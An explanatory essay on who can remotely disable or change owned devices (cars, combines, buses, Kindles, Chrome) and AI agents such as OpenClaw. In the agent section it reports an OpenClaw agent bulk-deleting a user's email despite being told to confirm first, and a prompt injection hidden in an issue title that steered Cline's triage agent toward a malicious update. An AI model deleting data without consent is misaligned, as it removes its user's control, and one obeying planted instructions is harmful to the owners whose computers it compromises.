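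Krueger's distinction also makes the case more worrying for borrowers. He said some dealers gave logins to hundreds of employees. A borrower who agreed to let the dealer stop the car was also trusting everyone with a password, including former employees who still remembered one. Paying on time gave no protection, because the intruder wasn't checking who was behind on payments.

Because the system recorded the commands, PayTeck could change all the passwords and give the dealership a list of steps to undo what the intruder had done.

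### Anti-theft units under the dashboard

A flaw reported in July 2026 let strangers control cars without a password. It affected units sold as KARR and SWDS, which dealers, mostly in Southern California, had been installing since 2017 to manage the cars on their lots and prevent theft. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers...* explains that the unit connects to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app can lock and unlock the doors, sound the horn and keep a parked car from starting. Dealers offer the system to buyers as a paid upgrade, but the unit stays in the car and remains active even if the buyer declines.

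All KARR units rely on the same secret key, so researchers who had worked it out could send commands to any car with a unit from up to five yards away. UC San Diego estimates that at least 2.2 million cars were vulnerable. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity in *CVE-2026-18411* (2026). Signed updates avoid this weakness because no device holds the signing key.

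The university describes what thieves could do with the flaw but doesn't report any thefts that used it. A thief would also need locksmith's tools to drive the car away after unlocking it. But public databases of Bluetooth signals record where some of these cars are, which would make a particular one easier to find.

Better design could have avoided the flaw. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six products of this kind in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* and found that three had robust security. They told KARR's maker about the problem on January 21, 2025, and it released the fix about 18 months later, on July 20, 2026.

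The fix also shows why automatic updates can help owners. Each owner has to install it through the KARR app, and many don't know they have a KARR unit. Removing one means opening the dashboard and cutting wires that run into the ignition system. If the units had been permanently connected to the internet, the maker could have repaired them all in a few days, but it would also have had lasting access to more than two million cars, some owned by people who had turned the product down.

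The researchers suggest avoiding this choice by requiring someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect. This would not have repaired the units already on the road, but it would have kept a stranger on the sidewalk from using them.

### Stolen combines in Chechnya

Remote locks seem to have worked much better in Ukraine. In spring 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol and sent some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) puts the total at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Satellite positioning showed where they had gone, and when the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

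The account of the harvesters that would not start comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for the person's safety. The German broadcaster DW adds some support, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen machines, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely. The car site The Drive pointed out that the reports did not identify who had sent the command, so it's unclear whether Deere, the dealer or somebody else made the decision.

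The lock made the stolen machines less valuable, at least for a while. It did not prevent the theft, apparently because the thieves didn't know about it, and it did not bring the machines back. CNN's contact said the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts and had found consultants in Russia to try to get around the lock. They may have had some success, since DW notes that American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to avoid its repair restrictions.

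The writer and activist Cory Doctorow was less reassured, arguing in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* that anyone could do to farmers anywhere what Deere had done to the looters. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* quotes him as saying that Deere's security was so poor that even moderately skilled hackers could use the company's tool.

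The Melitopol case doesn't support all of that. It suggests that somebody with legitimate access could lock a machine 700 miles away, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get the same access. Still, Doctorow doesn't need to show that hackers could do it easily. The Texas intruder needed only a colleague's password, and the potential damage here is much larger. If somebody stopped thousands of combines in the same week of harvest, farmers could lose crops worth far more than 27 machines, so even a small chance of that is worth taking seriously.

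### A bus test inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the transport company for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested what a foreign manufacturer could do to its vehicles. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL, into a mountain where no outside signals could reach them.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This access ran through a Romanian SIM card and extended to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus didn't have this weakness because it could not receive updates remotely. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, and according to Associated Press'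 *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), Ruter said that nobody could drive the buses remotely.

The words "in theory" are important here. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, published in November 2026, notes that Ruter reported no actual shutdown and that Yutong has called remote intervention technically impossible. The Danish transport company Movia told the Associated Press that Danish authorities knew of no such case either, and that the Norwegian tests had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus. Movia's description of the tests is compatible with Ruter's conclusion if "control" means driving, since a company can stop a bus without being able to steer it.

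Yutong's denial is harder to accept as it stands. A company that can replace the software in a power system can in principle install software that cuts the power, unless something else in the bus prevents this. That is true even if the company never built an off switch and has no wish to use one. The risk therefore isn't specific to China, as Movia and the Norwegian advisers both stressed. Countries differ in how much pressure a government could put on a manufacturer in a crisis, and a technical test can't measure that.

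Movia later commissioned a review from the consulting firm EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so its review can't settle the dispute with Ruter. Movia estimated that buying European-made electric buses in future would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million Danish kroner a year. A European bus with remote updates would also have the same weakness.

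Ruter is delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect the manufacturer's updates before they reach its buses, and it is developing firewalls to keep control local. According to the trade site Bus-News, Ruter can also take a bus offline by removing its SIM card. This works because the tested bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world.

Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarizes the transport secretary's assurance that mechanics update England's roughly 600 Yutong buses in a garage, not remotely. If that is right, an operator can run Yutong buses without the exposure that remote updates create, although it will usually get urgent fixes later.

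### Who can trigger the switch, and can the owner undo it?

Who officially controls a switch matters less than how many people can use it and how many devices each of them can affect. An iPhone owner's password controls that person's own devices, while a single password in Texas gave access to 1,100 cars. A single key worked on more than 2 million KARR units. A company can narrow this access without giving up the switch by requiring a second employee to approve each command, or by limiting how many cars one login can disable in a day. Either would probably have ended the Texas incident after a handful of cars.

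Remote control is also safer when owners know about the switch and are told when somebody uses it. People who had declined KARR had no reason to look for a fix. In Texas, drivers and the dealership wasted time on mechanical faults that didn't exist, which a text message naming the sender of each command would have prevented. Under two United Nations vehicle regulations that Britain adopted in November 2025, manufacturers must document software updates, carry them out safely and keep the vehicle's user fully informed, according to the Department for Transport's *Buses* (2026). Messages should go to the owner's phone as well as the dashboard, because a thief might be the one reading the dashboard.

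A safe remote shutoff should not stop a moving vehicle abruptly. The KARR units only keep a parked car from starting, and lenders say the same of starter-interrupt devices. Deciding what a device should do when its connection fails is harder because, as with smart locks, locking it strands the owner and leaving it usable helps thieves. A phone can reasonably stay locked, since its owner can usually borrow another, but a bus full of passengers or a combine in the middle of a harvest should keep working.

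Finally, someone has to be able to reverse a mistake quickly. The Texas dealership could do this once PayTeck told it how, but the drivers could only disconnect a battery or call a tow truck. An owner who can override the switch on the spot, for example with a code that works offline, doesn't have to wait for the company to discover its error. Lenders and theft victims will object that a borrower or a thief could use the override too. A code that works for only a day would limit that problem for lenders, since a borrower could reach a hospital but not keep using the car indefinitely. Ruter has a simpler override because it owns its buses and can remove their SIM cards, but it expects newer buses with more closely integrated systems to be harder to isolate.

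## Do harmless features make people accept remote control?

Most companies that can change or disable a device after the sale got that power for a purpose few owners would object to. Amazon wanted to deliver books, browser makers wanted to close security holes, and Ford wanted to stop thieves. Critics often suspect that such features get people used to remote control, so they later accept uses they would have refused at the start.

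### How to test the claim

This suspicion mixes two ideas, function creep and normalization. Function creep happens when someone uses a capability for a purpose other than the one that first justified it. Normalization happens when a power that people accepted for a harmless purpose comes to seem ordinary, so they resist later uses less. Function creep can happen without normalization, as when a company uses a power for a new purpose and its customers are furious.

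To show normalization, you need evidence that a company introduced a power for one purpose, that somebody later used it for another, and that the later use met less resistance than it would have if the company had proposed it at the outset. Press releases and court files can establish the first two points, but not the third. An experiment could test the third point. Researchers could give half of a group of car buyers a switch that only stops thieves, and a year later ask all the buyers to accept a switch for late payments. If the buyers who had lived with the theft switch agreed more often, that would support the claim.

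American cars fit the claim badly, because the harsher use of remote control came first. By 1997, lenders were using remote off switches against borrowers with little choice who paid late. About ten years later, GM announced that it could slow stolen cars, a use that most drivers would welcome.

### Zittrain's forecast and Thierer's reply

Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, explained why people might accept remote control. An ordinary PC runs any program its owner installs. That openness let outsiders invent things the PC's maker had never thought of, but it also let in viruses. Zittrain expected frightened and frustrated users to move to phones, game consoles and video recorders that only the maker can change. He thought each product was reasonable by itself, but that a wholesale move to them would be a great loss.

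Zittrain worried mainly about what other people would do with device makers' power. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite TV company EchoStar, which had lost a patent case to TiVo, to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes it had already placed with customers. Courts had long let officials seize counterfeit goods from warehouses, but officials did not go from house to house collecting those already sold. EchoStar's boxes regularly checked its server for new software, so it could comply by sending an update. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote, and no box had yet lost its recording function.

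The FBI had a carmaker reprogram an OnStar-type assistance system so that agents could listen to a car's occupants through the microphone meant for emergency calls. According to Zittrain, the public knows about this only because the carmaker formally objected.

These cases are good evidence of function creep, and they show that trusting the seller isn't enough, since a court or a police force can direct the seller. But they provide little evidence about normalization, because drivers didn't know the FBI was listening through a microphone and so couldn't have come to accept it.

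Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors free markets, thought such forecasts were too gloomy. Thierer (2009), in *Cato Unbound Debate*, wrote that similar predictions by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had proved largely unwarranted. In reviews of Zittrain's book the year before, he had accused Zittrain of offering a false choice, since open and closed devices can exist side by side. Thierer wanted a phone he could tinker with, even though tinkering made it slower and less reliable. His wife wanted one that just worked, and he saw no reason why she shouldn't have it. He also expected competition to discipline companies, because rivals would take Apple's customers if it let outside developers onto the iPhone and then shut them out.

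Zittrain quotes the law professor David Post, who made the similar point that a world with 400 million open PCs does not become less inventive when people add 500 million locked TiVos to it.

Thierer and Post seem right about computers and door locks, since buyers can easily find ones that nobody controls remotely. Their argument is much weaker for farm machines. It also assumes that buyers can tell which products are remotely controlled before they pay, but the FTC's test shoppers usually couldn't find out how long a product would be supported. Thierer quoted the economist Bruce Owen, who said that whether people overreact to security fears is an empirical question. Whether competition protects owners is also an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how much it costs them to switch products.

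### Why a second use costs less

A power can spread to new uses without anybody changing their mind. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) is about political decisions rather than devices, but its analysis helps here. It defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. Among the many ways it describes this happening, the earlier decision can lower the cost of the later one or change people's attitudes.

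Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing a remote switch costs a carmaker $100 per car, and that the switch is worth $120 per car for recovering stolen cars and $60 per car for collecting debts.

- A switch for debt collection alone would lose $40 per car, so no company builds one.
- A switch for theft recovery earns $20 per car, so the carmaker builds it.
- Once the switch is in the car, the carmaker has already spent the $100. Using the switch for debts now brings in another $60 at almost no extra cost.

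Nobody in this example likes debt collection more than before, but preventing it now takes more protest. Before the switch existed, the price of installing it protected drivers even if none of them complained. Now that the switch is installed, the carmaker will hold back only if using it to collect debts would cost more than $60 per car in lost sales, lawsuits or fines.

A company that foresees both uses might even build a switch that theft recovery alone would not justify. If theft recovery were worth only $70, the carmaker would lose $30 on a switch used only for that, but would make $30 if it also used the switch to collect debts. The carmaker could truthfully advertise help with stolen cars, even though it would not have built the switch without the prospect of collecting debts.

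Volokh's own example is a vote on street cameras. In it, 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want cameras with both. Of the people who like cameras, 30 percent think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42 percent (70 percent of the 60) and fails. A proposal for plain cameras also attracts 14 percent from the moderate group, so it gets 56 percent and passes, since Volokh assumes that 55 percent is enough. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition. The city has already paid for the cameras, so the objection about cost disappears and the proposal gets 60 percent, which means the moderates' earlier votes helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

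A company needs even less than this because it doesn't have to win a vote among its customers, so the mechanism probably works more easily for devices than for laws. Volokh's suggested defenses also apply to devices. Just as a city could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, a carmaker could build a theft switch that only the owner's phone can trigger. He also points out that a firm legal limit on the later use can make people more willing to accept the earlier one. A driver who knew that no lender could use the switch would have one less reason to refuse it.

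Volokh's other mechanism, changed attitudes, is closer to what people usually mean by normalization. People often lack the time to judge a rule for themselves, so they treat its existence as evidence that it is sound. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides accepted the phone ruling and argued only about whether the internet was comparable. Volokh expects this effect where people have no strong feelings, where the subject looks complicated, and where they trust whoever made the rule. Software updates meet at least the first two conditions for most owners.

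People may also remember a broader justification than the original one. Volokh imagines that red-light cameras could lead some people to conclude that the government may film anything in public. GM set narrow conditions for its slowdown feature, but years later drivers might remember only that a company can slow a car when it has a good reason, which a lender can also claim to have.

That is plausible, but Volokh calls his predictions about attitudes unproven and notes that an early decision can also make a later one less likely. Unlike his cost mechanism, which depends mostly on arithmetic, the attitude mechanism depends on psychology that researchers have tested in experiments.

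### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what people now call the foot-in-the-door technique. In one, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing all their household products. About 53 percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier call.

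In the other experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Only 17 percent of people who had received no earlier request agreed. Among those who had accepted a small sign about safe driving two weeks before, 76 percent agreed, although a different person made the second request. Even among people whose earlier request was about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed.

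The normalization claim would be well supported if device owners behaved like this, but later studies found much smaller effects, and none has reproduced one as large as the original. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis that pooled the existing experiments, found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that means about 58 percent agree after a small request and 42 percent agree without one. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

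The technique can also fail. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the large request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. People who had agreed to the small request were more likely than a control group to agree to the large one in only three of the four combinations. Burger (1999) reviewed the literature in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that several psychological processes operate at once, including reactance, the urge to resist when people feel someone is limiting their freedom.

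These results transfer poorly to devices. The meta-analysis found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as road safety, whereas people buy thermostats mostly for their own benefit. Its results also depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, and a useful feature is a fairly large incentive. Most importantly, the experiments measure whether people agree to a second request, but Amazon did not ask Kindle owners whether it could delete *1984*, and the FBI did not ask drivers about the microphone. The experiments fit a case like GM's better. A driver who had accepted the slowdown feature to help end police chases might be more willing to agree if GM later asked to share the car's location with police more widely. Even there, a correlation of 0.17 implies only a small effect.

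### What buyers think they have agreed to

If people misunderstand what they are buying, we can infer little about what they accept from their failure to object. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle tested for this misunderstanding in *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"*, using a fictional online shop called MediaShop. In 2016 they surveyed 1,299 American internet users who had recently paid for digital books, music or films, or planned to. Each person chose a title and saw one of four product pages. Three pages sold a digital copy, with either a "Buy Now" button, a "License Now" button or a short notice listing what buyers could and could not do. The fourth sold a physical copy with a "Buy Now" button.

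Of the 333 people who saw "Buy Now" on a digital product, 83 percent thought they would own it and 86 percent thought they could keep it as long as they wanted. "License Now" corrected some of these mistakes, and the short notice corrected many more. When Perzanowski and Hoofnagle asked people what the button or notice meant to them, 141 of the 327 who saw the notice mentioned some limit on their use, compared with one of the 333 who saw "Buy Now."

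Each digital product page also linked to the full terms, and 14 of the 970 people who saw one (1.4 percent) clicked the link. Nobody in the survey was spending real money, so they had less reason to read the terms than real customers do. But people also miss terms when they think they are joining a real service. In a 2018 study, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a made-up social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the students missed that clause and others like it.

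Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, objected that the "Buy Now" study's thesis is simplistic because the study never asks what owning something means. This is a fair criticism of the 83 percent figure, since Perzanowski and Hoofnagle themselves treat that answer as a general impression that nobody can prove wrong. It is a weaker criticism of the 86 percent figure, because a buyer either can or can't count on keeping a book, and Kindle customers have learned that they sometimes can't. In 2017 Perzanowski, in *"Digital is cheaper" & other bogus arguments*, called the study the only published one of its kind, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

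Device buyers may be a little less confused than these shoppers, because they do own the hardware. They may also be more confused, because a device looks like ordinary property and a film download doesn't. In either case, the finding is stronger evidence of ignorance than of normalization, since people can't get used to a power they don't know about.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the details of the cases and asks only what the claim needs to know.

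| Case | First purpose | Later use | Could owners refuse the later use? | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-car assistance | Emergency help and directions | The FBI listened through the microphone | No, because it was secret | Little, since hardly anybody knew |
| Starter-interrupt devices | Making borrowers pay | One servicer allegedly disabled cars of people who weren't in default | No | Complaints, then a federal lawsuit |
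| Kindle | Delivering books | Amazon deleted two novels | No | Outcry, an apology, a lawsuit and a promise |
| Revolv | Running the hub | Nest shut the hub down | No | Outcry, refunds and an FTC inquiry |
| Deere | Setting up and diagnosing controllers | Deere kept the full repair program for dealers | Only by changing brands | Lawsuits, two settlements and state repair laws |
| Chrome | Installing security fixes | Google installed an AI model | Google did not ask first | Complaints about consent and disk space |

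Some of these cases are poor tests of the claim. Starter-interrupt devices never had a harmless first purpose, and Nest ended a service rather than finding a new use for its connection. The Kindle and Deere cases best match the situation the claim describes, but people strongly resisted the later use in both. In-car assistance is the only case in which people hardly resisted a very intrusive use, and secrecy explains that better than familiarity does. Chrome fits the cost mechanism well because its updater already installed software without asking, so Google could add a large AI model without new permission from users.

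The public reactions in the table probably make owners look more combative than they are. People write about deleted novels and dead hubs because someone complained, but new uses that nobody minds rarely make the news. Sidewalk, the shared wireless network Amazon built from its customers' devices, is one of the examples that drew less protest. A full list of the new uses companies have made of their remote access might include many more like it.

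### Other reasons people might not object

Some owners may not object because they think they got a good deal. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle note that consumers seem to choose sensibly between ownership and temporary access when they can see the trade they are making. In 2014, the use of music streaming services grew by 54 percent, while sales of vinyl records grew by more than 50 percent. People could choose cheap temporary access or a copy to keep. Many owners would also knowingly accept some remote control in exchange for automatic security updates.

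The trade is harder to call fair when buyers can't see what they are giving up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that a seller can remove buyers' rights and keep the price high as long as enough buyers don't notice. Many people in the "Buy Now" study said they would pay more to keep the rights that come with ownership. People may not pay what they say they would in a survey, but their answers suggest that they weren't knowingly giving up those rights for a discount.

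Other owners have no real alternative. When borrowers with bad credit take a starter-interrupt device because they need a car, we can't tell from that whether they find it acceptable. The best way to distinguish this explanation from normalization would be to offer a similar product without the switch at the same price and see who takes it.

Resignation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because owners who have given up behave just like owners who have come to think remote control is normal. The difference should appear when they get an easy chance to change things, because resigned owners will take it. Some farmers sued Deere after living with its software for years, and state legislators keep introducing repair bills. It seems much more likely that owners had lacked an opportunity to act than that they had stopped minding.

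### When owners did object

The backlashes against Amazon and Wink are the strongest evidence against the idea that harmless features make people more accepting of remote control. Kindle owners already relied on Amazon to send books to their devices, and Wink customers already depended on the company's servers, but both groups objected as soon as the companies used their control in a new way. Both companies then backed down at least partly.

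The viral video about the Ford Bronco fits the claim even less well. If decades of remote shutoffs had made them seem ordinary, a story about a missed payment should not have attracted so much attention. But many viewers had probably never heard of a starter-interrupt device.

But protest has mostly changed how companies use remote control, and has rarely removed it. Annual ebook sales rose from 10 million in 2008 to 510 million in 2014, and Amazon can still delete a book from a Kindle. Buyers may have trusted Amazon's promise, never heard about the deletion, or decided that the risk was small. Deere still writes the repair program. Companies that keep this control can use it again at almost no expense, so little deters them except what people are willing to do in response.

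## Who can change or switch off an AI agent on a user's own computer?

One company usually holds the tether to a thermostat or a tractor, but an AI agent depends on several companies, and each may hold some of the four powers over a different part of it. For example, even if someone installs an agent on their own computer and keeps a copy of every file in the program, the agent can stop working because the company that runs its AI model has closed their account.

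### The layers of an agent

People run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent released in November 2025, on their own computers. Anyone may read, copy and change its code. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has access to a person's whole digital life, including email, calendar, files and chat apps, and it can act without waiting for a request.

OpenClaw is agent software, a program that gives an AI model tools, memory and permissions. It sends the model the user's request along with relevant information, such as the text of an email. The model sends back an instruction, for example to search a website for flights. The software carries out the instruction and sends the model the result, and this cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

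An AI agent runs on top of the computer's operating system, such as Windows or macOS. The owner can stop everything on the computer by unplugging it. The operating system's maker can change the system through updates, and could observe almost anything the agent does, because its software runs beneath every other program. The maker can also block programs from opening. Apple, for example, checks Mac apps from outside its store for malware and can later withdraw its approval, after which Macs normally won't open the app. On most PCs, an owner who objects can install a different operating system.

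The maker of a closed agent program usually holds all four powers over it. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped letting at least some users of its desktop agent install certain extensions from local files. These extensions connect the agent to other programs. OpenClaw users can refuse updates, but then they miss security fixes. Accepting updates means trusting whoever controls them. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used another AI agent to sort incoming problem reports. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report with an instruction to that agent hidden in its title. The attacker then exploited further flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

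A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and the agent reaches it over the internet. The company receives everything the agent sends, so it can observe the agent's work. Because the model chooses each step, the company can also change how the agent behaves by replacing the model, without changing any file on the user's computer. It can refuse requests from one account or retire the model for everyone. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the computer's owner runs a downloaded copy with software they control, the model's developer can't observe, change, repair or switch off that copy.

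The agent also needs accounts with other companies, such as an email provider, an airline and a bank. Each company sees its part of the work and can refuse to do it.

An agent follows rules that the developer trains into the model, rules in companies' terms of service, and instructions from the user. The user's instructions are the weakest of these. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer it was running on. If the agent software had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, that check would not have depended on the model following her instruction. An OpenClaw user can add such a check, but only the company that makes a closed program can add one to it.

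### One trip, three setups

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical smart lock owner, gets an email inviting her to a wedding in Denver. She wants an agent to read it, then book and pay for a flight under $400.

Ruth could use a company-run agent such as OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. She tells her email provider to let the agent read her messages, and the provider issues a digital permission that works until someone withdraws it. The agent reads the invitation, picks a flight using a model OpenAI chose, and pays with a card Ruth has connected. OpenAI can observe every step, change the model or the rules before her next trip, decline certain purchases, or suspend her account. Ruth can still stop the agent without OpenAI's help by withdrawing the permission at her email provider and blocking the card at her bank.

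She could instead install OpenClaw on a spare computer and connect it to a hosted model such as Claude. OpenClaw fetches the invitation from her email provider, but it has to send the text to Anthropic so that the model can work out the date and place, and it has to send the list of flights too. Anthropic therefore sees much of what OpenAI would have seen, although Ruth's instructions and saved records stay on her computer. If Anthropic refuses a request after the agent has chosen a flight but before it has paid, the booking stops. Ruth can then connect OpenClaw to another company's model and continue, though she may have to adjust her instructions.

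If she runs an open-weight model on the same computer, the invitation only passes between her own programs, and no model company sees it. Her email provider, the airline and her bank still see the parts they handle, and the airline can still block automated visitors.

| Who withdraws | Company-run agent | OpenClaw with a hosted model | OpenClaw with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model company closes Ruth's account | Nothing works | Files and rules remain, but the agent can't act until she connects another model | Everything works |
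| The model company retires one model | The agent continues with whatever model the company chooses next | She has to choose a replacement | Everything works, with no newer version |
| The operating-system maker stops sending updates | Works, and she can move to another device | Works, but security gets worse | Works, but security gets worse |
| The operating-system maker blocks the agent program | She can probably reach the agent another way, such as a browser | Stops until she moves her files to another system | Stops until she moves to another system that can run the model |
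| The email provider, airline or bank closes her account | That step fails | That step fails | That step fails |

The table lists these companies separately, but one company can provide several layers. Google supplies email, a browser and hosted models, so a user who depended on it for all three could lose much more in one dispute.

### Anthropic and outside agent software

Many people ran OpenClaw on Claude through a flat-price monthly subscription. In spring 2026 Anthropic emailed subscribers that this would end on April 4, and a user posted the email on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*. Subscriptions would still cover Anthropic's own agent software, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, but people who kept using OpenClaw with Claude would have to pay for each use.

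Claude subscribers who used OpenClaw could still use the model, but no longer at the subscription price, so the change was closer to Wink's surprise monthly fee than to the Revolv shutdown. But a higher price can make an agent that works all day too expensive to run. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit that equaled their subscription price, $20 to $200 for individuals, and expired after 90 days. According to *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, they could also spend it on outside products.

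According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's stated reason was that it designs its own tools to reuse text its servers have already processed, which makes each request cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) adds that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Subscriptions already had usage limits, but a flat price works for the seller only if most customers stay well below them, and agents can run day and night. This makes the higher price reasonable, but the subscription still covered Claude Code, which is also an agent. Its cheaper requests partly explain the exception, but the rule also gave Anthropic's own agent software an advantage over its competitors. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

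In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agent software again, paying from a separate monthly credit. Many users criticized this too, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. On June 15, Anthropic said in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that it had paused the change and that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". It did not explain how this fit with the April email. Anthropic's terms still forbid developers to offer Claude logins in their apps or to send requests through users' subscriptions. A subscriber who relied on OpenClaw would have had to follow all these changes to know whether the next month's bill would be $20 or several hundred dollars.

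This case partly supports Thierer's expectation that rivals would take a restrictive company's customers. OpenAI tried to attract Anthropic's users, and OpenClaw users could switch easily because they kept their agent software. It's unclear whether that competition caused the pause.

Google restricted or suspended some OpenClaw users' accounts. According to a post in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the terms of Google's coding tool, Antigravity, list using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as a violation that could lead to suspension. In *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, another user asked Google to lift a suspension, writing that they had only wanted to try their AI subscription in another program and hadn't known about the rule. A few forum posts can't show how often this happened. One user in the first thread wrote that the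 lockout covered only Antigravity, which would have left their email working.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its own app, ChatGPT, in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back for paying customers after protests. On January 29, 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). It acknowledged that some customers had earlier asked for more time to move their work to another model.

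The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is a fair reason to stop offering it, since running each model takes up computing capacity that could serve many more people. But 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is very many people, and some had grown attached to the model.

OpenAI kept the models available, for the time being, to software that connects directly through its API for developers. An OpenClaw user who paid for GPT-4o that way would have noticed nothing on February 13. OpenAI also promises advance notice before it retires a model from the API, and the notice periods it publishes there are longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists six months' notice for two image models and about the same for Agent Builder, a tool for building agents that was scheduled to shut down on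 November 30, 2026. Developers who had used Agent Builder had to rebuild their agents with other tools.

### The 4 GB model in Chrome

In these cases a company withdrew something from its own servers. Users may not control a model that runs on their own computer either. Google's Chrome browser, for example, can download Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the computer and powers features such as scam detection and writing help.

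In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, published on May 4, 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff describes how the model reached one of his Macs. On April 23 he created a new Chrome profile, the folder where Chrome keeps one user's data, for an automated privacy test. The test loaded websites and waited five minutes on each, and nobody typed or clicked anything. On April 29 Hanff noticed about 4 GB of model files in the profile. He found in macOS's log of file changes that Chrome had created a folder for the model on the afternoon of April 24 and had moved the finished file, weights.bin, into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.

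The installation took 15 minutes on a profile that was already a day old, but TechRadar's *'The climate costs are insane'* wrongly reported that the model appeared within 15 minutes of the profile's creation.

The cause of the download is less certain. Google's developer guide, *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), says the download usually starts when a website or other application first calls one of Chrome's AI functions. Hanff's test involved visiting many websites, so one of them may have triggered the download. Hanff blames a Chrome setting that allows background downloads. His main finding holds either way, because Chrome put a large file on the computer without asking anyone.

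Hanff also writes that Chrome downloads the model again after a user deletes it. He relies mostly on reports from Windows users and doesn't describe deleting the file from his test profile and seeing it return. Google's guide covers only the case in which Chrome itself removes the model, after which Chrome doesn't download it again until an application requests it.

Google holds most of the four powers over this model even though it is stored on the user's disk. Chrome tests the computer's graphics performance to decide which version to install. It checks for a new version each time it starts and switches to it while the browser is running. It also deletes the model when disk space runs low, even if an application is using it. According to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, an analysis by the security firm TrendAI, any site with a secure connection can run the model without asking the user.

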